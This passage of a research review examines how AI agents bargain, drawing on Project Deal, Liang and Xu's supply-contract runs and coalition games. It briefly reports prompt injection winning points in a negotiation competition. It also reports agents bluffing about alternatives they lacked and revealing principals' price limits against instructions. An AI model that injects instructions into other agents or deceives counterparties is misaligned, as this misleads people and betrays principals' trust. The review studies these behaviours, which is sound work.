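In the three-round game, all fallbacks were zero. For the versions in which players knew who would propose next, the following table shows the average share of the prize that first proposers got when their offers passed, and how often first offers split the prize about equally among everyone they included.

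| Rounds | Predicted share | Share at Caltech | Share at Irvine | Equal offers at Caltech | Equal offers at Irvine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95% | 70.0% | 60.9% | 15% | 14% |
| Two | 100% | 60.2% | 49.5% | 25% | 51% |
| Three | 100% | 50.2% | 42.8% | 60% | 83% |

The three-round figures for equal offers come from games in which someone else would propose next. Many of these offers still left a player out. In those games, 77 per cent of all offers at Caltech and 52 per cent at Irvine were for a pair. A typical proposer became more generous to one partner but not to the whole group.

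A general taste for equality can't explain this change, because it should have affected the single-round game too. In that game, inequality had no measurable effect on votes once the researchers accounted for each voter's own share. In the three-round game, people at both universities were more likely to reject unequal offers. They may have used fairness as a guide when they could no longer tell how strong their position was.

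Equal offers also made financial sense in the three-round game. Judging by the actual votes, the first proposer at Caltech would have earned the most on average by trying to keep 76 per cent in the single-round game but only 53 per cent in the three-round game. At Irvine, the figures were 73 and 51 per cent. A selfish proposer who could predict the other students' votes would therefore have chosen a nearly equal split with one partner in the three-round game.

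The experiments also tested the prediction that proposers gain when everyone knows who will propose next. In the three-round game, this knowledge should have raised the first proposer's share from 67 to 100 per cent. At Irvine, first proposers whose offers passed got 42.8 per cent with it and 41.1 per cent without it. These students didn't benefit from the knowledge, but negotiators who can work through its consequences might.

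### What might carry over to AI agents

AI agents are also likely to seek the votes of whoever will accept less, because this takes only a little calculation and no particular sense of fairness. But they need to know each other's fallbacks, as the students did. Miller and colleagues expect that if fallbacks were private, people would exaggerate their toughness under unanimity but not under majority rule. An AI agent that hides or exaggerates its principal's fallback would face the same incentives.

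AI proposers are less certain to take as modest a share as human proposers do. That modest share depends on partners who turn down money rather than accept a low offer, which an agent that simply maximises its principal's payoff would not do. But language models learn from human writing and may pick up human ideas of a fair offer.

More capable agents might also make fewer of the errors that people made in the longer games. The Caltech students found the cheaper partner more often than the Irvine students, and their proposers kept more. But they too moved towards equal splits in the three-round game. Calculating well doesn't help a proposer much if the other agents can't follow the same reasoning, or if the proposer can't tell whether they will. AI agents could therefore continue to split equally even if they don't care about fairness.

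These habits could make a large difference to A, B and C when two votes are enough. If all three maximise their payoffs, they average 33.3, 36.7 and 30 points. If each proposer instead chooses the same partner as before but offers it 40 points, as the students in Bilbao most often did when their fallbacks were equal, the averages become 20 for A, 33.3 for B and 46.7 for C. A loses 13.3 points because partners now receive more, and A is in the coalition only when it proposes. A would average 33.3 again if the proposers shared the points equally among all three.

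## Do stronger AI agents get better terms in two-party bargaining?

Strength is most likely to decide the outcome when only two agents bargain, because the weaker agent has no third one to side with. An agent's strength may come from a more capable model or from its position (its fallback, patience and information). In experiments, agents with more capable models have usually got better terms, at least against weaker models from the same company. A better position has helped less than theory predicts, and some models haven't responded to it at all.

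### Opus and Haiku in the same market

In December 2025, Anthropic ran Project Deal, a market in which AI agents traded for 69 of its employees. Claude first asked each employee what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then traded on Slack, with $100 each to spend and no human involvement until trading ended. Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee's agent was equally likely to use Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

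The same people offered the same goods in all four markets, so Anthropic could compare each item's price under different models. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were 12 or 13 per cent of the average price, which was about $20. A broken folding bike sold for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did, with the same buyer both times. Anthropic compares these results with those of Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), who also studied how a model's size affects how well it negotiates.

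The terms depend on how much stronger one agent is than the other. If both sides moved from Haiku to Opus, the two effects would almost cancel, and the price would rise by only 23 cents. This fits the Nash bargaining solution with unequal weights, where one agent's weight can rise only if another's falls.

The estimates come from 782 completed deals, and the agents chose whom to trade with. Anthropic notes that Opus agents may have found better opportunities, in which case the figures overstate their skill at haggling. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. In one case, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid against each other, while a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and settled for $35. Some of the advantage may therefore come from attracting partners, which would not help an agent with only one possible partner.

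The employees with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, which would leave them little reason to look for a better agent. Haiku users rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 and Opus users at 4.05, on a scale where 4 is the midpoint. Of the 28 employees who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what they got with Haiku.

### Does it matter what the principal tells the agent?

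In Project Deal, instructions had less effect than the choice of model. Some employees wanted a friendly agent, while one asked for an agent that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers with aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Buyers with aggressive instructions didn't pay significantly less either.

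Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled version of the same idea, in which employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. Anthropic reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected the outcome more than the instructions did. The agents' main problem was that they knew too little about their own principals. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its principal's on 61 per cent of pairs, when random guessing would give 50. The agents could therefore trade well and still get a book their principal didn't want, whereas bargaining theory usually assumes that negotiators know their own payoffs.

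A much larger competition suggests that instructions do matter when every agent runs on the same model. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all used GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy or a job. The tenancy and job negotiations involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions.

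The researchers had another model rate how much warmth each set of instructions called for. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals, and this gave them more points overall in the tenancy and job negotiations. But they earned less per deal than colder agents did. Agents with dominant instructions claimed more in the deals they reached.

Rasmusen's model has a similar trade-off between better terms and the risk of no deal. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal 90 per cent of the time and gets 45 points from it, while a dominant agent reaches a deal 60 per cent of the time and gets 60 points. If they get nothing without a deal, the warm agent averages 40.5 points and the dominant one 36. If each has a fallback worth 30 points when there is no deal, they average 43.5 and 48. Toughness therefore works better for an agent with a fallback.

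The competition's results conflict with Project Deal's less than they might seem to. The competition's entrants tested and revised their instructions over several rounds, while Anthropic's employees described what they wanted in interviews of under ten minutes. The competition's large number of negotiations can also reveal small effects that a market of 69 people would miss. But the competition didn't assign warmth at random, and entrants who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways.

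Bargaining theory doesn't cover some of the methods that worked in the competition. One was *prompt injection*, writing messages that cause the other agent to do something it shouldn't. An agent can win points this way without having a better fallback, more patience or a more capable model.

### Stronger models from the same company and from others

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. The seller can make a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer can resell it for $60. They take turns proposing a quantity and a payment, and both get nothing if they haven't agreed after ten rounds.

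In one set of runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 negotiated against the weaker GPT-5-mini. The table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus, including runs where each model played itself.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 41.9% |

GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5-mini in the same role, whichever model it faced. Upgrading the buyer from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 gained only 2.7 percentage points against a GPT-5.2 seller, but 10.4 against a GPT-5-mini seller. When the two models faced each other, GPT-5.2 got about 59 per cent of the surplus, averaged over both roles. As a seller, GPT-5.2 held out longer than GPT-5-mini and earned $931 on average, compared with $680.

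Liang and Xu also had the three companies' strongest models negotiate with each other. Together with the runs in which each played itself, the buyer's shares were:

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-Max was the best buyer against every seller and the worst seller against every buyer. A single measure of skill can't describe this, because it would have to be high for buying and low for selling. Over the two roles combined, Gemini 3 Pro beat both its rivals, taking 56 per cent of the surplus against GPT-5.2 and 59 per cent against Qwen3-Max. It often opened by claiming more than 80 per cent. As a seller, Qwen3-Max tended to add a margin to its costs and leave the rest of the surplus to the buyer.

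Liang and Xu conclude that a model's provider predicts who gets the surplus more reliably than its capability does, but their evidence doesn't quite establish this. They matched models from different providers only when both were flagships, and their only match between a strong and a weak model used two OpenAI models. The results show that the top models of three companies bargain differently, but not whether such differences would outweigh a large gap in capability.

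Capability had a clearer effect on how much surplus there was to divide. When each model played itself, the flagships achieved 98.9 per cent of the possible surplus and the weakest tier 91.0 per cent. No flagship accepted a contract that lost money, but 19.2 per cent of negotiations in the weakest tier ended in one, as did 36.2 per cent of those with GPT-4o-mini. The competition used GPT-4o-mini for every agent, so its results on warmth and dominance may differ for agents that make fewer basic mistakes.

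Differences between providers persisted even when the agents could exchange only numbers, so skill at persuasion can't fully explain them. Words did matter for some models, though. When GPT-5-mini played itself, the buyer's share was 41.9 per cent with messages and 51.3 per cent without them. Liang and Xu contrast this with the competition, where agents negotiated in open conversation and gained from a warm style. They cite a later version of the competition, with 182,812 negotiations.

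### How much does patience explain?

Liang and Xu considered four factors that could affect how the parties divide the surplus: both sides' patience, the model's capability tier, the buyer's demand and who made the first offer. Together, these explain 15.4 per cent of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience contributes 13.8 of those 15.4 points, which is why Liang and Xu report that it accounts for 90 per cent of the explained variance. Most of the variation has other sources, which may include the provider (not one of the four factors) and randomness in the models' replies.

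The calculation uses only negotiations in which a model played itself, so the buyer and the seller were always equally capable. The figure therefore doesn't show whether patience matters more than a gap in capability.

The prompts gave both agents each side's discount factor, where a higher factor means more patience. The buyer got 70.9 per cent of the surplus on average when its factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 40.2 per cent when the factors were reversed. Liang and Xu's theoretical benchmark, which extends Rubinstein's bargaining model to a buyer with private information, puts these shares at about 91 and 13 per cent. Being the more patient side therefore raised the buyer's share by 31 percentage points, compared with 78 in the benchmark. All nine models split the surplus more equally than the benchmark.

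Making the first offer helped even less. For the patience levels in the experiment, Rubinstein's formula predicts an average advantage of about 8 points, but buyers got only 1.3 points more when they went first.

The agents also took much longer to agree than they should have, averaging 2.98 rounds compared with 1.25 in the benchmark. At the stated discount factors, this delay left them with 66 per cent of the possible surplus, compared with 96 per cent in the benchmark. More capable models weren't quicker. The flagships took 3.25 rounds and the weakest tier 2.75, although the flagships usually agreed on better contracts.

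A principal can also choose how patiently its AI agent bargains. A company that needs a contract soon could instruct its agent to bargain as if delay hardly mattered. In Liang and Xu's experiment, this often helped sellers. When the principal's true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if the prompt gave it as 0.9.

But buyers didn't always gain from more patience. With a true discount factor of 0.9, five of the nine models did better as buyers when the prompt stated a lower one. This doesn't fit Rubinstein's formula, in which a more patient player always gets a larger share. It may be because two patient agents bargain for longer, and the buyer loses more from the delay than it gains.

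The prompts presented the chosen discount factor to the other agent as a fact. A real principal would have to make its pretended patience believable, much as Schelling's house buyer needed the seller to know about his limit. If both principals succeeded, neither would gain an advantage, and their agents might take longer to agree.

### Do AI agents use their fallbacks?

Liang and Xu set both fallbacks to zero, so their results don't show whether these models can use a good one. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) varied the fallback in a house sale. The seller would accept $225,000 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. In an earlier experiment, people given this task typically agreed on $230,000, halfway between the limits.

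Shah and colleagues used four small OpenAI models, each negotiating with itself. In some versions, the prompts gave one party a strong alternative and little time pressure. In others, that party had a weak alternative and was in a hurry. The other party's position was neutral in both cases. With details about the house in the prompts, the median prices in thousands of dollars were:

| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
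|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, and a strong buyer should pay less. Only GPT-4.1-mini fit this pattern, and only as a buyer. With o4-mini, the weak seller got almost $9,000 more than the strong one. When the prompts left out the details about the house, changing the seller from strong to weak made no difference to any model's median price.

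The test doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of fallbacks. In the Nash formula, a better fallback works by raising the lowest price the seller will accept, but Shah and colleagues describe the price limit and the fallback separately. A model that takes the $225,000 limit at face value could reasonably conclude that a strong fallback changes nothing. However, the prompts also varied the time pressure, and by Rubinstein's reasoning the side in less of a hurry should have done better even with the same limits.

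Shah and colleagues write that negotiating ability does not improve with better models. Results from four small models from one company can't establish this, and GPT-5.2's advantage over GPT-5-mini is evidence against it. It is less clear whether newer models use leverage better. Liang and Xu's agents did respond to patience, but even their weakest tier, which includes GPT-4o-mini, did so. The prompts may explain the difference, because Liang and Xu gave their agents exact discount factors and a formula showing how delay reduced their payoff.

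To use a fallback, an agent must also be able both to reject worse offers and to demand more because it can walk away. In Ali's voting experiments, Qwen3-Next-80B reliably rejected offers worse than its fallback when voting under unanimity. The strength view depends more on the ability to make higher demands, since an agent that only rejects bad offers may still get none of the surplus.

### Keeping and using information

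Private information should help an agent get better terms, but only if the agent keeps it private. In the house sale, sellers using three of the four models often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. Some agents also claimed to have alternatives they didn't have, which can work as well as real ones if the other side believes them. o4-mini did this in 7 per cent of its negotiations without special power differences, compared with 3 per cent for people.

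In Liang and Xu's experiments, only the buyer knew whether its customers would want about 80 units or about 40. A buyer expecting high demand has a reason to pretend demand is low, because a seller that knew the truth would ask for more. Liang and Xu found signs of this pretence in about 14 per cent of a high-demand buyer's turns, on average. It was no more frequent in the conditions where theory gives buyers more reason to pretend.

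Sellers weren't good at finding out the buyer's true demand either. When they opened the bargaining, they proposed 60.5 units on average, roughly halfway between the two levels of demand. In theory, they should have made an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept. No version of the experiment told the seller the demand from the start, so we can't tell how much the buyer benefited from being the only one who knew it.

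### Adding a third agent

When all three agents must agree, an advantage in two-party bargaining may carry over. Suppose A runs on a stronger model than B and C and has the same advantage over each that GPT-5.2 has over GPT-5-mini, about 59 to 41. If we use these figures to set the weights in the Nash solution, A gets about 55 points, B 27.5 and C 17.5, instead of 50, 30 and 20. A would gain about as much from raising its fallback from 30 to 37.

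This calculation assumes that an agent's advantage over two opponents follows from its advantage over each one separately, which two-party experiments can't test. The results for Qwen3-Max also call for caution, because it bargained well as a buyer and badly as a seller. A, B and C are dividing points and have no such roles, so it isn't clear which result would apply to them.

When two votes are enough, the same skill could become a disadvantage. GPT-5.2 got better terms as a seller partly by holding out, but its buyer had nobody else to deal with, whereas B and C can deal with each other. With a fallback of 30, the dominant agent in the earlier example did better than the warm one. If two other agents made a deal that left the dominant agent with nothing whenever it failed to agree, it would lose that fallback, and the warm agent would do better again.

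## Does strength still pay when AI agents can choose partners?

Experiments with only two agents can't show how often a strong negotiator loses because the others settle without it, and most researchers who have studied larger groups of AI agents were asking other questions. The clearest evidence comes from trained agents and is about an agent's size rather than its model's capability.

### Trained agents in a voting game

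In 2020, Bachrach and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents on a voting game in which the five agents had weights that varied around 6. A team needed a total weight of 15, which three average agents could easily reach and two heavy ones sometimes could. If a member of the proposed team refused, either a new round began or the game ended and no one got anything.

In one example, the researchers give the agents weights of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Any three agents can win together. We can also work out which pairs can win, and from that calculate each agent's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all the orders in which agents could join a coalition.

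| Weight | Share of total weight | Winning pairs it belongs to | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.3% | 0 | 6.7% |
| 6 | 17.1% | 1 | 15.0% |
| 7 | 20.0% | 2 | 23.3% |
| 8 | 22.9% | 2 | 23.3% |
| 9 | 25.7% | 3 | 31.7% |

The agents with weights 7 and 8 have the same coalition position, since each can win with either of two partners. The heaviest agent has less than twice the weight of the lightest, but its Shapley value is almost five times as large.

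Bachrach and colleagues compared the agents' average rewards with their Shapley values on 20 sets of weights and found that most were close. Rewards also stayed close to Shapley values in a second version of the game with very different rules, where the agents moved around a 15-by-15 grid and formed teams by meeting in coloured patches. Each agent named the share it wanted, and the game ended when the agents in one patch had enough total weight and their demands added up to no more than the reward.

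Another test included sets of weights that give all five agents equal power. With weights of 5, 5, 6, 7 and 7, for example, no pair can win but every group of three can, so each agent has a Shapley value of 20 per cent. The weights still varied, but the rewards clustered around 20 per cent, as we would expect if extra weight brings a larger share only when it changes which teams can win.

The evidence that rewards depend on coalition position rather than weight is good but not conclusive. A heavier agent never has a lower Shapley value than a lighter one, so rewards that follow one measure will partly follow the other. The researchers compared the rewards with the Shapley values, but not with the weights alone. When some agents had a much stronger position than others, the rewards were more equal than the Shapley values. Splitting the rewards by weight would also give more equal shares in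 the table above, so this difference could mean that weight had some influence of its own.

The researchers suggest that the agents deviated because of how they learn, since each agent has to find a good strategy while the other four keep changing theirs. Misjudging their positions didn't cause this. A small neural network could learn to calculate the Shapley values almost perfectly, and when the researchers showed the agents everyone's values, the rewards followed the same pattern as before.

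Perfectly rational agents wouldn't match the Shapley value exactly either. Bachrach and colleagues solved a version of the game with a known number of rounds, in which two agents have a weight of 0.4, three have 0.2, and a team needs a total weight of 1. With ten rounds, each heavy agent can expect 31.5 per cent of the reward and each light one 12.4 per cent, compared with Shapley values of 30 and 13.3 per cent. Rational play here makes the shares slightly less equal than the Shapley values, so it doesn't explain why the trained agents' shares were more equal.

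### Skill and timing in the same game

The researchers compared their agents with hand-written programs to measure the value of skill. A program that set its expected share in proportion to its weight earned 17.8 per cent of the reward on average, compared with 20.3 per cent for a trained agent with the same weight. A second program, which set its expected share in proportion to its Shapley value, earned 18.5 per cent.

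The two programs differ only in their rule for dividing a team's reward. The second program's advantage therefore supports the view that coalition position matters, but the advantage is small, and the researchers don't test whether it is statistically significant. The larger gap, between both programs and the trained agents, is better evidence that skill still helps when agents can choose partners. Both programs picked a winning team at random and rejected half of the offers that gave them exactly the share their rule called for. A trained agent could learn to choose teams and respond to offers better.

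In the example with weights from 5 to 9, the heaviest agent's Shapley value is 25 percentage points higher than the lightest agent's, while a trained agent earned only about 2 points more than the programs. This suggests that position can matter much more than skill. But the comparison is rough, because the first figure is a prediction for an unusually unequal set of weights and the second is a measured average. A worse program would also have lost by more, and Bachrach and colleagues accept that a well-designed one might beat their agents.

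A strong bargaining position helps an agent less if it can't act early. In the grid version, the researchers moved the heaviest agent's starting point up to ten squares away from the nearest patch, while the others always started fairly close to one. When the heaviest agent started next to a patch, it could begin forming a team before the others and demand a large share. Its weight and Shapley value were the same when it started far away, but its share fell sharply because the lighter agents had time to form a team without it. A language-model agent that replies slowly could lose out in the same way if its rivals don't have to wait for it.

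None of these agents had a fallback, so the experiment can't test the prediction that a better fallback hurts under majority rule. We don't know whether agents trained this way would learn to avoid A because of its fallback of 30.

The same distinction between size and position applies to companies whose models advise many people at once. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) describes a game with ten players, each choosing a number from 1 to 100. Players win only if they belong to a group of exactly four that chose the same number. One language model advises five of the players, a second advises four and a third advises one. The first model can tell four of its players to choose the same number, but adding the fifth would make the group too large. The second model can use all four of its players, so it gets the highest average payoff per player, although the first gets slightly more in total.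 This is a constructed example rather than an experiment, but it shows why an extra player, like an extra seat in parliament, may add nothing.

### More capable models in larger groups

An agent's strength can come from its capability as well as its size. For language-model agents, the more pressing question is whether a more capable model still gets better terms when it negotiates with several others. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models and up to ten agents per game. The agents divided items, bargained over a treaty or decided together which projects to fund. The researchers measured capability by each model's rating on LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of different models.

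More capable agents increased the total gains, but they also took more of the surplus from weaker agents. Suppose three agents would split a surplus of 50 points equally, and one of them then switches to a better model. If the surplus grows to 60 and the improved agent takes half, the other two drop from 16.7 points to 15 each. Zhang and colleagues find that play shifts from fair to exploitative within the range of current frontier models, so this is already a concern.

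*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* also varied how much each model could reason before it acted, and found that more reasoning didn't reliably improve bargaining results. Another version of the paper adds that greater capability doesn't always bring better results when competition is intense. Coalitions are one possible explanation, since agents have more reason to avoid a strong partner when every point it takes is a point they lose. But a capable agent could also overreach in a competitive negotiation with a single opponent, so this result is weak evidence about coalitions.

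It is also unclear which kinds of negotiation protect weaker agents. Zhang and colleagues report that treaty bargaining was more robust to differences in capability than the other two games. A related Princeton senior thesis, also called *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), found the strongest signs of exploitation in dividing items and in negotiating diplomatic accords, which seems to be much the same as the treaty game. In the project-funding game, the agents' main difficulty was coordinating when money was short. The two studies may use different measures or versions of the games, but together they do little to support the idea that treaties are safe for weak agents.

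The thesis describes its results with more than two agents as preliminary. They suggest that a capable agent can keep its advantage in a larger group, and sometimes increase it, through coalitions and *focal points*. A focal point is a proposal that stands out, so people or agents settle on it without agreeing on it beforehand.

If a capable agent is better at writing such proposals, its skill would work much like an extra right to propose. When two votes are enough, if A runs on the best model and the group votes on A's proposal half the time, A averages 50 points instead of 33.3. Under this explanation, a capable agent gains because it sets the terms more often, which supports the view that the rules decide the outcome as much as it supports the view that strength does.

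The thesis's measure of exploitation can mislead when some agents can decide without the others. For dividing items and negotiating accords, it compares the agents' payoffs with the Nash bargaining solution, which for A, B and C is 50, 30 and 20 points. If B and C voted to take 50 points each, by this measure they would have exploited A, even though all three might run on the same model. When all the agents must agree, a share above the Nash solution is better evidence that one agent negotiated better than another, because no agent could have been left out.

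Smaller models may differ too little in negotiating skill for any of this to matter. *SocialGym* (2026) compares ten models in a tournament of 18 games and can reliably rank 38 of the 45 pairs of models across all the games. In its two economic games, bargaining and card trading, only GPT-5-mini stands out, and the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, comes second. Across the games that call for negotiation, the nine models other than GPT-5-mini have ratings within 27 points of each other. On the standard rating scale, a 27-point lead means winning about 54 per cent of the time.

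These results don't necessarily conflict with the advantage Zhang and colleagues found. Four of the ten models have at most 4 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and the most capable model did come first. An advantage in negotiation might appear only above a certain level of capability. *SocialGym* also finds that the models' ratings are about three times as spread out in open-ended games as in single-round ones, so a single vote between A, B and C would probably understate how much a better model could gain from a long negotiation.

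### Conceding agents and demanding ones

An agent that concedes too easily usually gets a worse deal when negotiating with one other agent, but in a larger group the same habit could also make it a popular partner. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied both tough and conciliatory bargaining in a three-player trading game.

Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Chips of other colours are worth between 10 cents and $1, with private values that differ from player to player. Players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and each makes three offers. If both of the other players accept, the computer picks one of them at random. A trade therefore needs only two of the three players. The third keeps its chips, whereas a majority could leave A with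 less than its fallback.

The researchers ran the game with 216 people, then ran it again from the same starting positions with AI agents. Some agents were 2024 language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Others were *Bayesian agents*, programs written for this game that estimate how much the other players value each colour. They revise these estimates after every accepted or rejected offer, then make the offer with the highest expected gain.

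Groups of Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 per cent of the greatest possible total gain. People and GPT-4o achieved between 54 and 69 per cent, depending on the number of colours, and Gemini 1.5 Pro between 42 and 45 per cent. The Bayesian agents tended to ask for more chips than they gave, and the others often refused. The language models tended to give more chips than they asked for, sometimes as many as five for one, and some of their offers would have left them worse off. Other copies of the same model accepted most of these offers.

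Having two possible partners makes demanding offers more attractive, because the proposer needs only one of them to accept. Suppose a demanding offer would earn the proposer $2 and each recipient has a 40 per cent chance of accepting it, while a modest offer would earn $1 and has an 80 per cent chance. With one recipient, both offers are worth 80 cents on average. With two recipients who decide independently, the demanding offer has a 64 per cent chance of success and is worth $1.28 on average, compared with 96 cents for the modest one.

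But the experiment doesn't show that demanding agents take money from conceding ones, because Qian and colleagues never mixed different kinds of agent in one group and mainly measured the group's total gain. A language model that gave away too much to one copy of itself could get it back from another. It would probably lose much more if it traded with two Bayesian agents, but this hasn't been tested.

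The language models also traded in a poor order, often giving away chips early that they later needed for a better offer. In one example, a player gains $1.80 by swapping nine red chips for nine blue ones. The next offer, ten blue chips for ten of its red ones, would have gained it $2, but it has only one red chip left. In a further test, having the models draft several offers and choose between them didn't improve the results much, which fits what Zhang and colleagues found about extra reasoning.

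Under majority rule, conceding could work better than it did in this study, but an agent would do best to accept only slightly less than its rivals. The language models gave away far more than they needed to.

### One deal after another

Real negotiators often build an agreement from a series of smaller deals, so the choice of a first partner can affect every later deal. Benac, Ma and colleagues created games to study this in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026). They interviewed frontline negotiators and based some of the games on position papers from a climate negotiation exercise.

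Each turn, one player chooses a partner and offers a deal in which players commit to certain actions. Nobody can withdraw a commitment later. The payoffs depend on which goals the commitments have achieved by the end, and a goal that benefits one player may harm another. Two players can therefore make a deal that hurts a third, as under majority rule. Some goals bring gains gradually, while others bring nothing until every necessary commitment is in place, so a player may have to accept an early loss to achieve the second kind.

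The researchers compared several ways for a program to judge an offer. One counts only the payoff if the game ended immediately. Another treats the goals a player wants as certain to be met anyway, which makes the program less likely to accept any deal that could help bring about a bad outcome. A third treats harmful plans by others as possible whenever those players have a credible reason to carry them out, which makes the program more likely to accept losses now to secure progress. No method did best in every kind of game.

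This makes it harder to treat negotiating skill as a single quantity that an agent carries between negotiations. Even in two-party negotiations, Qwen3-Max was a good buyer and a poor seller. With several partners, an agent's results may also depend on whether how it plans suits the structure of the game. However, the programs here aren't language models and they know every player's goals, so a language model might adapt better or struggle more.

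The benchmark scores the players' total gain, so it can't yet show who wins. The total is 40 if two players gain 30 points each and the third loses 20, but only 30 if all three gain 10. A method that helps two players exploit the third could therefore score higher than one that benefits everyone. Researchers could use the same games to test whether strength or coalitions decide the outcome by giving the players different methods and recording each player's payoff.

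### Who shapes a coalition agreement?

*Digital Pantheon* does record how much each party gets, measured in policy rather than points. Its agents represent the three parties that formed the Flemish government in Belgium after the 2019 election: N-VA, CD&V and Open Vld. The researchers trained each agent on its party's manifesto and ran the negotiation over 22 policy areas three times. They then had another language model trace the clauses of the final agreement back to the manifestos.

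A party gets three points for a clause that survives intact, two for a weakened one and one for a clause that combines several parties' ideas. Clauses that the agents invented count for nothing. The average shares of influence were:

| Party | Seats | Share of coalition's seats | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-VA | 35 | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| CD&V | 19 | 27.1% | 31.8% |
| Open Vld | 16 | 22.9% | 28.2% |

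The largest party had the most influence in every run, but less than its share of the seats. This may be partly because the coalition needed all three parties equally. A majority in the 124-seat parliament requires 63 seats. The three parties had 70 together, but no two of them had more than 54. This would suggest that each party should have 33.3 per cent of the influence. The actual shares were about halfway between that figure and the parties' shares of the seats.

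We shouldn't read much into this pattern, because N-VA had several advantages at once. The model trained for N-VA also played the *formateur*, the person who leads the talks on forming a government. In that role, it wrote the drafts and judged whether the parties had reached a balanced agreement. The researchers also told it how much voting power each party had, using an index similar to the Shapley value. N-VA's influence could come from its size, its control of the draft or the instructions about voting power.

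An early test suggests that control of the draft affected the outcome. When the formateur, the agent that writes the draft, was a general model without the party training, it favoured moderate parties despite having the same information about voting power. A better test would let the smallest party's agent write the drafts and see whether the parties' order of influence changed.

The scoring also affects the result. N-VA earned about three quarters of its points from clauses that survived intact, while most of Open Vld's came from joint compromises. A scale that valued the two more equally would narrow the gap between the parties. The score counts every clause the same, so a party that won one expensive promise could appear weaker than one that won several minor ones.

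More importantly for the question of alliances, the three agents couldn't choose other partners. N-VA couldn't threaten to govern with a different party, and neither smaller party could try to form a government without N-VA. The simulation is therefore closer to a negotiation in which everyone must agree than to one in which two agents can leave out the third.

### Choosing partners without bargaining over shares

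*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* has the opposite limitation, because its agents choose their partners freely but never negotiate over what each will receive. Six agents, two each running on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, sort themselves into groups to answer questions. A formula gives each group a value based on its members' abilities. Every member counts as receiving an equal share of that value, so an agent can't offer a partner more to join or accept less to be included.

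If we applied this rule to A, B and C, the two agents in any winning pair would get 50 points each. Neither A's fallback nor any agent's skill would change that split. The study therefore can't show who wins the bargaining, because its rule fixes the split in advance.

It tests whether language models form stable groups. The researchers call a division into groups stable if no agent would rather move to another group or be alone. They report that 41.8 per cent of runs ended in a stable division when they only asked the agents what they preferred, and 58.4 per cent when the agents reasoned step by step. The figure reached 73.2 per cent when the prompt also told the agents to consider each group's abilities, expected results and coordination costs.

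But the study's own formula gives the agents no reason to form groups at all. It takes the best score that any member has in each of three skills, averages these scores, and subtracts a cost of 0.15 × k^1.3 for a group of k agents. In the paper's worked example, the first agent has scores of 0.68, 0.30 and 0.40, and the second has 0.40, 0.65 and 0.30. Together they are worth

(0.68 + 0.65 + 0.40) / 3 − 0.15 × 2^1.3 = 0.21,

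or 0.10 each. The paper compares this with a group of all three agents, which is worth only 0.02 each, and leaves out the option of working alone. By the same formula, the first agent alone is worth 0.46 − 0.15 = 0.31, and the other two are worth 0.30 and 0.34. Each would get about three times as much alone as in the pair.

The same is true of the six agents in the experiment. Each is worth at least 0.51 alone. Even in a pair with perfect scores in all three skills, each member would get only 0.32, and larger groups would do worse. By the formula, the only stable division is therefore for every agent to work alone.

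In one run that the paper describes as stable, a lone agent running on GPT-4 joins two others because its skill in mathematics complements their knowledge of facts. According to the formula, this move cuts its payoff from 0.57 to 0.04. The researchers judged stability by asking the agents again whether they wanted to move, so the result seems to measure how consistently the models stated their preferences rather than whether they chose the groups that gave them the highest payoff.

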